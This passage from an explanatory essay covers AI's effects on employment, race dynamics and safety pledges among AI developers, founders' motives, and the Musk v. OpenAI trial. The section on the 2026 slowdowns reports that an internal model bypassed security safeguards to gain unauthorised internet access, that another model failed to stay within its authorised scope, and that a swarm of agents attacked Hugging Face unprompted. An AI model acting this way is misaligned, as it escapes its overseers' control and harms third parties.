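The matching also can't show whether a product replaces anyone. A design program that illustrators use and a system that draws without them both concern illustration, but only the first has illustrators as its intended users. Since the model looked for intended users, it probably missed some of the products most likely to replace people. The matching also weighted all companies equally, so a start-up with two employees counted as much as one with a billion dollars. Frontier developers' own products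 weren't in the sample.

The zones are also uncertain. After allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5 percent of the remaining variation in their ratings came from differences between tasks. People who did the same task often rated it differently, so a few more answers could have moved many tasks into a different zone. The experts rated the AI of early 2025, and AI may now be able to do some tasks that were too hard for it then.

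### How people use AI at work

Businesses are more likely than individuals to delegate tasks to AI. Anthropic's Economic Index counts working together with Claude as augmentation and handing it a task as automation. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business use through its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, was automation. On the Claude website and app, the figure was about 50 percent. Data from November 2025 showed the same difference between businesses and individuals.

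The June 2026 edition included a survey of 9,700 Claude users. Shinde reports in *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work next year* that the people who delegated most were also the most hopeful about their job security, opportunities and pay. Delegation may help them, but people with secure jobs may also find it easier to experiment, and anyone who had already lost a job to AI was less likely to be in the survey. In conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations, Claude assisted people more than it replaced their effort.

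Whether people delegate a task to Claude doesn't show whether anyone lost a job. A programmer who hands Claude a tedious bug and moves on to better work counts as automating. If an employer has three people collaborate with Claude on work that used to take five, that counts as augmenting, even though two people have lost their jobs. Much of the traffic is also programming, which The Decoder reports is moving from the website to the API. This can change the automation and augmentation figures for both the website and the API even if nobody works differently.

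Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) looks more directly at the effect on jobs. Its researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI, much as Brynjolfsson would have predicted. But they were Anthropic's customers, and managers may be reluctant to tell a supplier about layoffs.

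Anthropic's hiring has changed in a similar way. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior jobs had become a smaller share of the company's technical openings. By August 2026, its AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Employees produced more code and closed more sales, but had trouble keeping up. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken non-technical employees half the working week. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and independence, which are harder for inexperienced applicants to demonstrate.

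### Young workers' jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns Americans aged 22 to 25. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others.

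Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. Companies were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, which agrees with what Anthropic's customers described. They weren't dismissing young workers in those jobs at a higher rate.

The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate work. It didn't appear in occupations where people mostly collaborated with Claude, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in those occupations. This is the most direct evidence that replacement and assistance affect jobs differently. But companies may automate first in occupations where they already planned to hire less, which would produce the same pattern.

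Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI is the cause, and they test several other explanations. One is that higher interest rates discouraged hiring, since rates started rising a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The result barely changes when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth.

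Remote work is a more serious rival explanation, because it may make companies less willing to train beginners. Using professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and young people's jobs was much weaker after adjusting for remote work. In the payroll data, the same adjustment reduces the gap only from 18 to 15 points. The results seem to differ mostly because the data are different.

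Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the largest difference, halving the gap to about 9 points. Adding interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The payroll records are not enough to establish whether adjusting for education is right. AI may be especially good at what universities teach, so the adjustment could wrongly remove part of AI's effect. But the pandemic may instead have left recent graduates less prepared, in which case the adjustment is right and AI matters less.

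Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, then lost ground before ChatGPT was released. By November 2022 they were back to about their 2018–2019 position relative to other occupations, and they kept falling for more than three years afterwards. This makes it less likely that the later fall was partly a return to normal.

National data show a weaker effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could have been chance. ADP's data overrepresent large companies and exposed occupations. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain. AI is probably reducing the hiring of young people in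 some occupations, but nobody yet knows by how much.

If so, the people harmed are easy to overlook. A graduate whom a company never hires doesn't appear in its layoff figures and has no colleagues there to object on her behalf.

### Workers who are also customers

Even a good measure of what workers want wouldn't show what the public as a whole wants, because workers are also customers. In the study by Shao and colleagues, tracing lost luggage was one of the two tasks workers least wanted AI to take over. A passenger who has lost a suitcase mostly wants it back, and may not care whether a person or an AI finds it.

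Suppose AI lowers the price of a service, saving ten million customers $200 a year each, while 20,000 workers each lose $40,000 a year in pay. Customers gain $2 billion a year and workers lose $800 million, for a net gain of $1.2 billion. But a displaced worker who also uses the service gains $200 and loses $40,000. If the same thing happened in 50 services, a person who used all of them would save $10,000 a year, which would still leave a displaced worker $30,000 worse off.

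The example assumes that employers pass their savings on to customers. Employers that face little competition may keep prices the same and take the savings as profit, so displaced workers would lose their jobs without getting lower prices. The eight in ten Americans who want the government to protect workers may have this in mind, or they may value a secure job more than cheaper services.

Workers and customers have less reason to disagree about AI doing work that nobody does now. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can ask an AI about her lease without taking business from any lawyer. But the developer can't base its price on a salary the AI would replace, and the tenant can pay very little.

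## How competition changes what developers do

Competition between developers usually helps their customers, but it also puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. A developer that spends an extra year testing a model may lose customers, researchers and investors to a rival that doesn't. Race dynamics are the pressure on developers to move faster or take more risk because they fear a rival will get ahead. This pressure can lead two companies to each release a model early, even though the managers of both wanted more time.

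### When trust is enough

Suppose two developers each have a powerful new model and can release it now or test it for another year. In this example, with invented figures, leading the market is worth 100 to a developer and coming second is worth 20. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of leading, worth 60 on average. If only one releases now, it leads. But if either releases now, there is a risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows the first developer's expected payoff when that risk is 20 percent and when it is 50 percent. The second developer faces the same choice.

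| First developer | Second developer | First developer's payoff at 20% risk | First developer's payoff at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 60 | 60 |
| Hurries | Waits | 80 | 50 |
| Waits | Hurries | 16 | 10 |
| Hurries | Hurries | 48 | 30 |

At a 20 percent risk, each developer does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry and get 48 each, though they would get 60 each if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to wait don't help much, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still does best by breaking its own.

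At a 50 percent risk, a developer that expects its rival to wait prefers to wait too, because 60 is more than 50. But if it expects its rival to hurry, it will hurry, because waiting wouldn't prevent the disaster and would leave it in second place. With these figures, waiting is better only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to wait. Inspectors who could confirm that both companies were still testing would be enough to stop this race. The prisoner's dilemma would also require a penalty of more than 20 for hurrying, to cancel the gain from hurrying alone.

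Once the risk passes 40 percent, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of trust, in which each developer prefers to wait if its rival also waits. This threshold would be much lower if coming second were less bad. For example, if leading were worth 70 and coming second 50, the threshold would be about 14 percent.

Developers may also disagree about which game they are in because they estimate the risk differently. If one company puts the risk at 50 percent and another at 20 percent, the less worried company will hurry, and the more worried one will hurry too because it expects this. The public then faces extra risk in return for getting the product a year sooner.

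In June 2026, Anthropic publicly favoured a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). This position fits the game of trust, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could also take it, expecting that so many rivals would never agree.

### A race between many teams

Real races can involve more than two companies, and each can take more or fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so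 a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams and ranges from 0, when teams don't mind who succeeds, to 1, when they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and would now be more likely to cause a disaster if it did. The gain equals the cost when

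s = μ / (e × n)

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ at 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. With five teams it is 70 percent, because each team is less likely to win and so gives up less by gambling.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ still at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

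| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams, but it becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a strong team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 over a bitter rival, with enmity at 1, therefore gives a safety level of only 0.2.

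Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not always. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make it less likely that a weak and reckless team will win.

These results are worrying for an industry that publishes its test scores and whose leaders are close together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But the model covers only information about capability. Information about a rival's precautions could make a race safer, as the inspectors would in the two-developer game.

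The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. In practice, a company that sells to banks may win customers by being more reliable, so some safety work can help it compete. The model leaves out regulators and covers only a single race. It shows why hostility and a narrow lead can make a race more dangerous, but because of these simplifications, its percentages aren't estimates of the real risk from AI.

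### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

If another competitor usually makes a race more dangerous, a company that worries about AI needs a good reason to enter. The usual reason is that a less careful developer would otherwise build the same technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a similar idea behind Anthropic's founding, that a careful company's existence could lower the overall risk from AI.

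If the newcomer has no effect on how careful its rival is, entering lowers total risk only if

q × (rival's risk − own risk) > risk added by a faster race

where q is the chance that the newcomer displaces the rival. Suppose the rival has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, the newcomer has a 10 percent chance, and q is 0.3. Entry then lowers the total risk by 3 points, from 20 to 17 percent. But if the extra competitor makes everyone hurry and this adds 4 points, the total rises to 21 percent. The newcomer has made the world more dangerous even though it is twice as careful as its rival.

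Nobody can measure these numbers well, and the people who estimate them often want to start the company. Founders tend to expect success, so their estimate of q is too high. They also tend to think they are more careful than others, which makes the difference in risk look larger, and they can easily overlook the pressure they put on other companies. If the newcomer's own risk were 15 percent instead of 10, the benefit of displacing the rival would fall to 1.5 points. OpenAI and Anthropic have both justified building advanced AI by saying they are cautious, but they can't both be the more careful one. Estimates from informed people with no shares in any developer would be more convincing.

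Amodei's best reply is that Anthropic can also make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. If Anthropic's example cut the rival's risk from 20 to 15 percent, the total risk would be 13.5 percent, or 17.5 percent after adding the 4 points from a faster race, and the world would be safer with Anthropic in the race.

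*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, provides better evidence of this influence than Amodei's own account. It reports that safety frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

However, Amodei concedes that a company can influence others more when it is ahead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and is drawing others into both races. He thinks this isn't worth it because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Since Amodei also says that a company can still influence others from behind, the case for being ahead depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back, and whether that influence is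 worth the extra speed.

### Promises about competitors

OpenAI recognised the danger of a race in its 2018 Charter. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. This would work like a merger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, leaving one fewer team in the race. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is to AGI, so it can keep competing without clearly breaking the promise.

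In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

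This clause is reasonable if the rival's release has already made a dangerous capability available to everyone, because OpenAI would then prevent little harm by withholding it. But if every developer had such a clause, one reckless release could lead developers across the industry to weaken their safeguards.

Anthropic made a stricter promise and later withdrew it. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out the safeguards it would need at each capability level. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic can't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

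In February 2026, Anthropic removed that commitment, explaining that the industry hadn't agreed on the risks as the company had hoped. Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

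This reasoning matches the payoff table, where a developer that waits while its rival hurries gets the worst result and doesn't prevent the disaster. But if Anthropic's caution depends on what its competitors do, the developers with the weakest protections still help set the pace of development, including at Anthropic.

Semafor also quotes an Anthropic board member describing the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek story, Odysseus asked his sailors to tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. A company under competitive pressure has a similar reason to commit itself in advance, because it will least want to slow down when a rival is about to overtake it.

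Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. Outsiders can learn more from these about what the company is doing, but they are weaker protection than a commitment to stop. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, so even people who follow the company closely may struggle to track what it has promised.

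Anthropic's share prospectus shows how much competition now affects the company's plans. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic won't slow down alone. Its plan to keep up with rivals by automating AI research could also make its models harder to check. According to the filing, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, AI systems that build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

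### The slowdowns of 2026

Despite this pressure, OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays in 2026. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

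These decisions show that competition doesn't always determine what developers do. But a model that escapes its limits could also damage OpenAI, so a company acting only in its own interest might have stopped too. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down and gave two main reasons. AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and, without anyone asking them to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

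Admitting outside evaluators is the only step Anthropic committed to taking unilaterally. It is easier for a company than slowing down, but Amodei calls it the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Such verification matters most in the game of trust. OpenAI made the same commitment. Mowshowitz thinks both companies have fallen short of it, because giving outsiders the same access as an employee is awkward for a company with trade secrets to protect.

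The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Some AI company employees also wanted a slower pace, and Amodei's essay links to their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges worried some start-up customers. A start-up that builds its product on Claude has reason to worry if its competitors can use a model that is improving faster.

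Anthropic went further on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage when a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks would allow more work on security and alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before its staff can use a new frontier model to make future models more capable.

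Anthropic's delay is better evidence of caution than OpenAI's pause, because no incident forced it. The six-week delay was also a large part of a lead that rarely exceeds a few months. Anthropic faced active competition, since Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

However, after its share sale Anthropic could afford a delay better than most companies. Its smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei expects this to make up some of the lost time. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language report, cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that slowing down suits developers financially because each more capable model costs much more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, but a broker recommended them that same day and the company also joined a major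 index, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution.

Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its successors, about four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic has imposed on itself. Anthropic may be willing to wait longer if its rivals have to wait too, or it may just be starting small. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company could drop them as it dropped its pause pledge.

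OpenAI made its own proposal a few hours later. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, and common standards so that more careful companies don't lose out. UA.News points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, standards without penalties won't stop them from racing.

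Competition law may also make it harder for rival developers to slow down together, because regulators may treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Regulators have good reason to be suspicious, since companies that agree to hold back better products can harm their customers. A public rule could slow every developer without a private agreement, although critics worry that the leading companies would shape the rule to keep newcomers out.

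### Rivalry with China

Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Most Americans also want to stay ahead of China, even though most want AI to develop more slowly. Because the public shares the developer's stated aim, it would be wrong to treat rivalry with China as only an excuse for making money.

The argument about China is another version of "someone worse will build it" in which the rival is a country. It depends on how likely China is to take the lead if American companies slow down, how much more dangerous that would be, and how much risk the race itself adds. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. One such delay probably wouldn't let China overtake, but several might.

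The United States can also try to preserve its lead by slowing China down. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, and that there was no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He supports controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. These measures would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to want them whatever it believes about authoritarian states.

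In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such controls could help or fail. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead divided by the enmity. If the controls doubled the lead, the leader could take up to twice the precautions, but if they also doubled the enmity, its precautions would stay the same.

Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough that competition from China is not a strong objection to a pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei would still refuse, fear of China can't be his main reason for opposing one. Amodei does give other reasons, including AI's great benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely. But his essay describes a pause as undesirable as well as infeasible, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's support in June for a pause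 across several countries.

Staying ahead of China doesn't require American companies to race each other. A speed limit on all of them would reduce the American lead somewhat, but no American company would fall behind another by obeying it. Someone who wants both slower development and an American lead could reasonably support such a limit while the lead lasts. If Chinese developers caught up, that person would have to choose between the two.

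A limit that covered both countries would avoid that choice, but no authority above the two governments could punish either for breaking it. They would need ways to check on each other, as the developers in the game of trust do. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei. A hotline could help after an accident, but it wouldn't show either government how fast or how carefully the other was building AI.

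## Prestige, curiosity and conviction among the people who build AI

Developers have motives besides money and rivalry. Many leading researchers could have retired years ago, and some have turned down offers worth more than they could easily spend. They may want credit for a great discovery, enjoy the work, or believe that AI will save millions of lives. These motives often benefit the public, but they can also lead developers to take risks that most other people wouldn't take.

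### Credit for being first

In 1957 the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists fight so bitterly over who discovered something first because they are expected to be original and are rewarded mainly with recognition. Once a scientist publishes a result, anyone can use it, so the only thing she still owns is the credit. Merton didn't think vanity was enough to explain the disputes, because modest scientists argued too, and so did bystanders who had nothing to gain.

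This arrangement usually serves the public, because scientists have to publish a discovery to claim it. But AI companies can get the credit while revealing much less. A company can announce a record score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, without explaining how it trained the model. Its rivals learn that the result is possible, but not how to reproduce it.

Records also attract money. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that in 2013 DeepMind published results for a system that had learned to play seven Atari video games. The system beat every earlier program at six of them and played three at a superhuman level. Weeks later, Google bought the company, reportedly for half a billion dollars. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company chases records because its staff want admiration or because its owners want to sell it.

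The greatest prize of this kind would be reaching AGI first, and only one company can win it. Suppose that in the two-developer race from the previous section, leading the market is worth 70 and coming second is worth 50. If hurrying carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, a developer whose rival waits gets 60 on average by waiting too and 56 by hurrying, so it waits. If being first also brings fame that the developer values at 60, waiting is worth 90 and hurrying is worth 104, so it hurries, exposing the public to the risk of disaster for fame the public doesn't share.

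Developers also compete for the researchers who might win that prize. In 2025 Altman said Meta had offered members of his team $100 million signing bonuses. That July, Zuckerberg told *The Information* that the people he was recruiting wanted as few staff reporting to them and as many chips as possible. Researchers with more chips can run bigger experiments, which satisfies their curiosity and improves their chances of a famous result. Because chips are expensive, even researchers who care little about money have a reason to want their employer to earn a lot of it.

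### "Technically sweet"

Curiosity and the wish for credit often produce the same behaviour. But if a rival solved the problem first, a curious researcher would be glad to read the answer, while one who wanted the credit would be disappointed.

The best-known remark about the pull of curiosity comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about how to use it only once it works. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), shows that he was explaining some advice about the hydrogen bomb, though people often quote the remark as a comment on the atomic bomb. He then added that the atomic bomb had gone the same way.

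In October 1949, Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised the US government against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon an evil thing in any light. At a hearing about his security clearance on 13 April 1954, Oppenheimer testified that the committee had objected because it disliked the weapon, not because it thought the weapon couldn't be made. Yet he said he couldn't imagine the committee taking the same tone if it had known in 1949 what physicists knew by early 1951, when the technical prospects looked much better. He also recalled that the committee's later reports on the hydrogen bomb never mentioned the moral questions again.

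Curiosity wasn't the only explanation Oppenheimer gave. Later in his testimony, he said that if the committee had known more about the technology, it would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon from the Soviet Union. That argument is about a rival and doesn't depend on finding the design interesting. He also had a reason to play down his moral objections, because the government was questioning his loyalty, partly over his opposition to the bomb.

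Geoffrey Hinton's research helped make modern AI possible. According to The New Yorker, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society in London in 2015 that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

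When Hinton said this, he didn't expect AI to match people before 2070. He later came to think it might happen much sooner, and in 2023 he left Google and began warning about it in public. Curiosity was no longer enough to keep him working on AI once the danger seemed near. Other researchers may respond differently, since Hinton was 75 by then and had already made most of his discoveries.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

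Outsiders rarely see what the founders of an AI company write to each other, but *Musk v. OpenAI*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, made a good deal of it public. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning the charity into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

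Some of the emails concern who would control AGI. In September 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company that could raise more money. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but Sutskever thought the negotiations had shown how much it mattered to him. Sutskever also asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying with the nonprofit.

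A few months later, Musk proposed taking control, either by owning most of a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The others refused, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

In these emails, it is hard to tell whether a founder feared someone else's power or wanted power himself. The founders had started OpenAI partly because they worried about Google controlling AGI. A founder who thinks AGI would be disastrous in the wrong hands has a public-spirited reason to keep control of it, but a founder who simply likes power would want control too. Sutskever's objection applied to both, because he wanted a structure in which nobody could become a dictator, whatever their intentions.

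Brockman also wrote about money in his private notes. Fortune (2026) quotes a note from September 2017 in which he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

That November, Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Afterwards, Brockman wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to that. He went on, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B Corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose. Brockman also acknowledged that Musk would be right to say they hadn't been honest with him.

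Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff read the notes as evidence that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given Musk false assurances to enrich themselves. OpenAI replied that Musk's team had taken the notes out of context, and that Musk was attacking a competitor after failing to gain control of it. Some other evidence supports OpenAI's account. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, whom Bloomberg Government describes as a board member, told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that the judge also saw signs that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

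The note about a lie is conditional, and OpenAI didn't set up its for-profit arm until 2019, more than a year later. The note is better evidence about honesty than about greed, because a founder who wanted a for-profit company only to pay for computers might also have hidden the plan from a donor who was threatening to leave.

The billion-dollar question is more direct evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich. At the trial he testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. That is a reasonable thing to ask someone who says the mission comes first. But few founders give away most of their shares while they still run the company, and the stake's value in 2026 doesn't show how strongly money influenced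 him in 2017.

Other founders have claimed less interest in money. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. A billionaire who gives away 80 percent is still very rich, and nobody yet knows whether the founders will keep the pledge. Even if they do, the pledge limits only their financial gain, and a founder can have great power over a company without owning any of it.

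### What the court left undecided

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims.

The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits for suing as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued in 2024 and said he hadn't understood the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier, and the jury agreed. Fortune reports that the judge said there was substantial evidence for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

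The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, or whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, which the judge had earlier called a toss-up. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also didn't have to consider whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or whether Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away OpenAI's employees.

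Both sides claimed more than the verdict supports. Musk said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, only when they had done it. OpenAI's lawyer said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. But the finding that Musk sued too late doesn't show whether his claim was true, and neither does the fact that he competes with OpenAI.

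Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested the appeal would be difficult because the date the deadline passed is a question of fact. His company xAI also had an appeal before that court that summer, but it concerned a separate dispute over data centre trade secrets, according to International Business Times.

The case could never have tested whether OpenAI acted as the public wanted. Sam Brunson, a law professor quoted by Fortune, says that donors who dislike how a charity spends their money can normally do nothing except stop giving, unless the charity lied to get it. Musk's lawyers therefore had to focus on what the founders had told him. Outside the courthouse, demonstrators carried signs saying that the real losers were ordinary people. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)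 that companies run by people like Musk and Altman were developing a hugely important technology outside any government-led initiative.

### Faith in what AI will do

Many AI developers believe that AI will end disease and poverty, and some believed it long before it was profitable to say so. At the same Royal Society meeting in 2015, Hassabis spoke of building artificial scientists to work on disease, poverty and climate change. His systems were still playing computer games then, and The New Yorker describes them as hopeless at long-range planning. He has kept that aim for more than a decade.

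Amodei has given a personal reason for wanting faster medical research. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that his father had died in 2006 of an illness that became far more curable within a few years. Someone with that experience may judge a year's delay mainly by how many people die because of it. Many patients and their families would agree, so this motive can bring a developer's wishes closer to those of part of the public.

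Surveys suggest that many AI researchers are hopeful but few are certain. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Slightly more respondents wanted AI progress to speed up than to slow down. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, and most of them didn't work for frontier developers, so these figures may not match opinion inside those companies.

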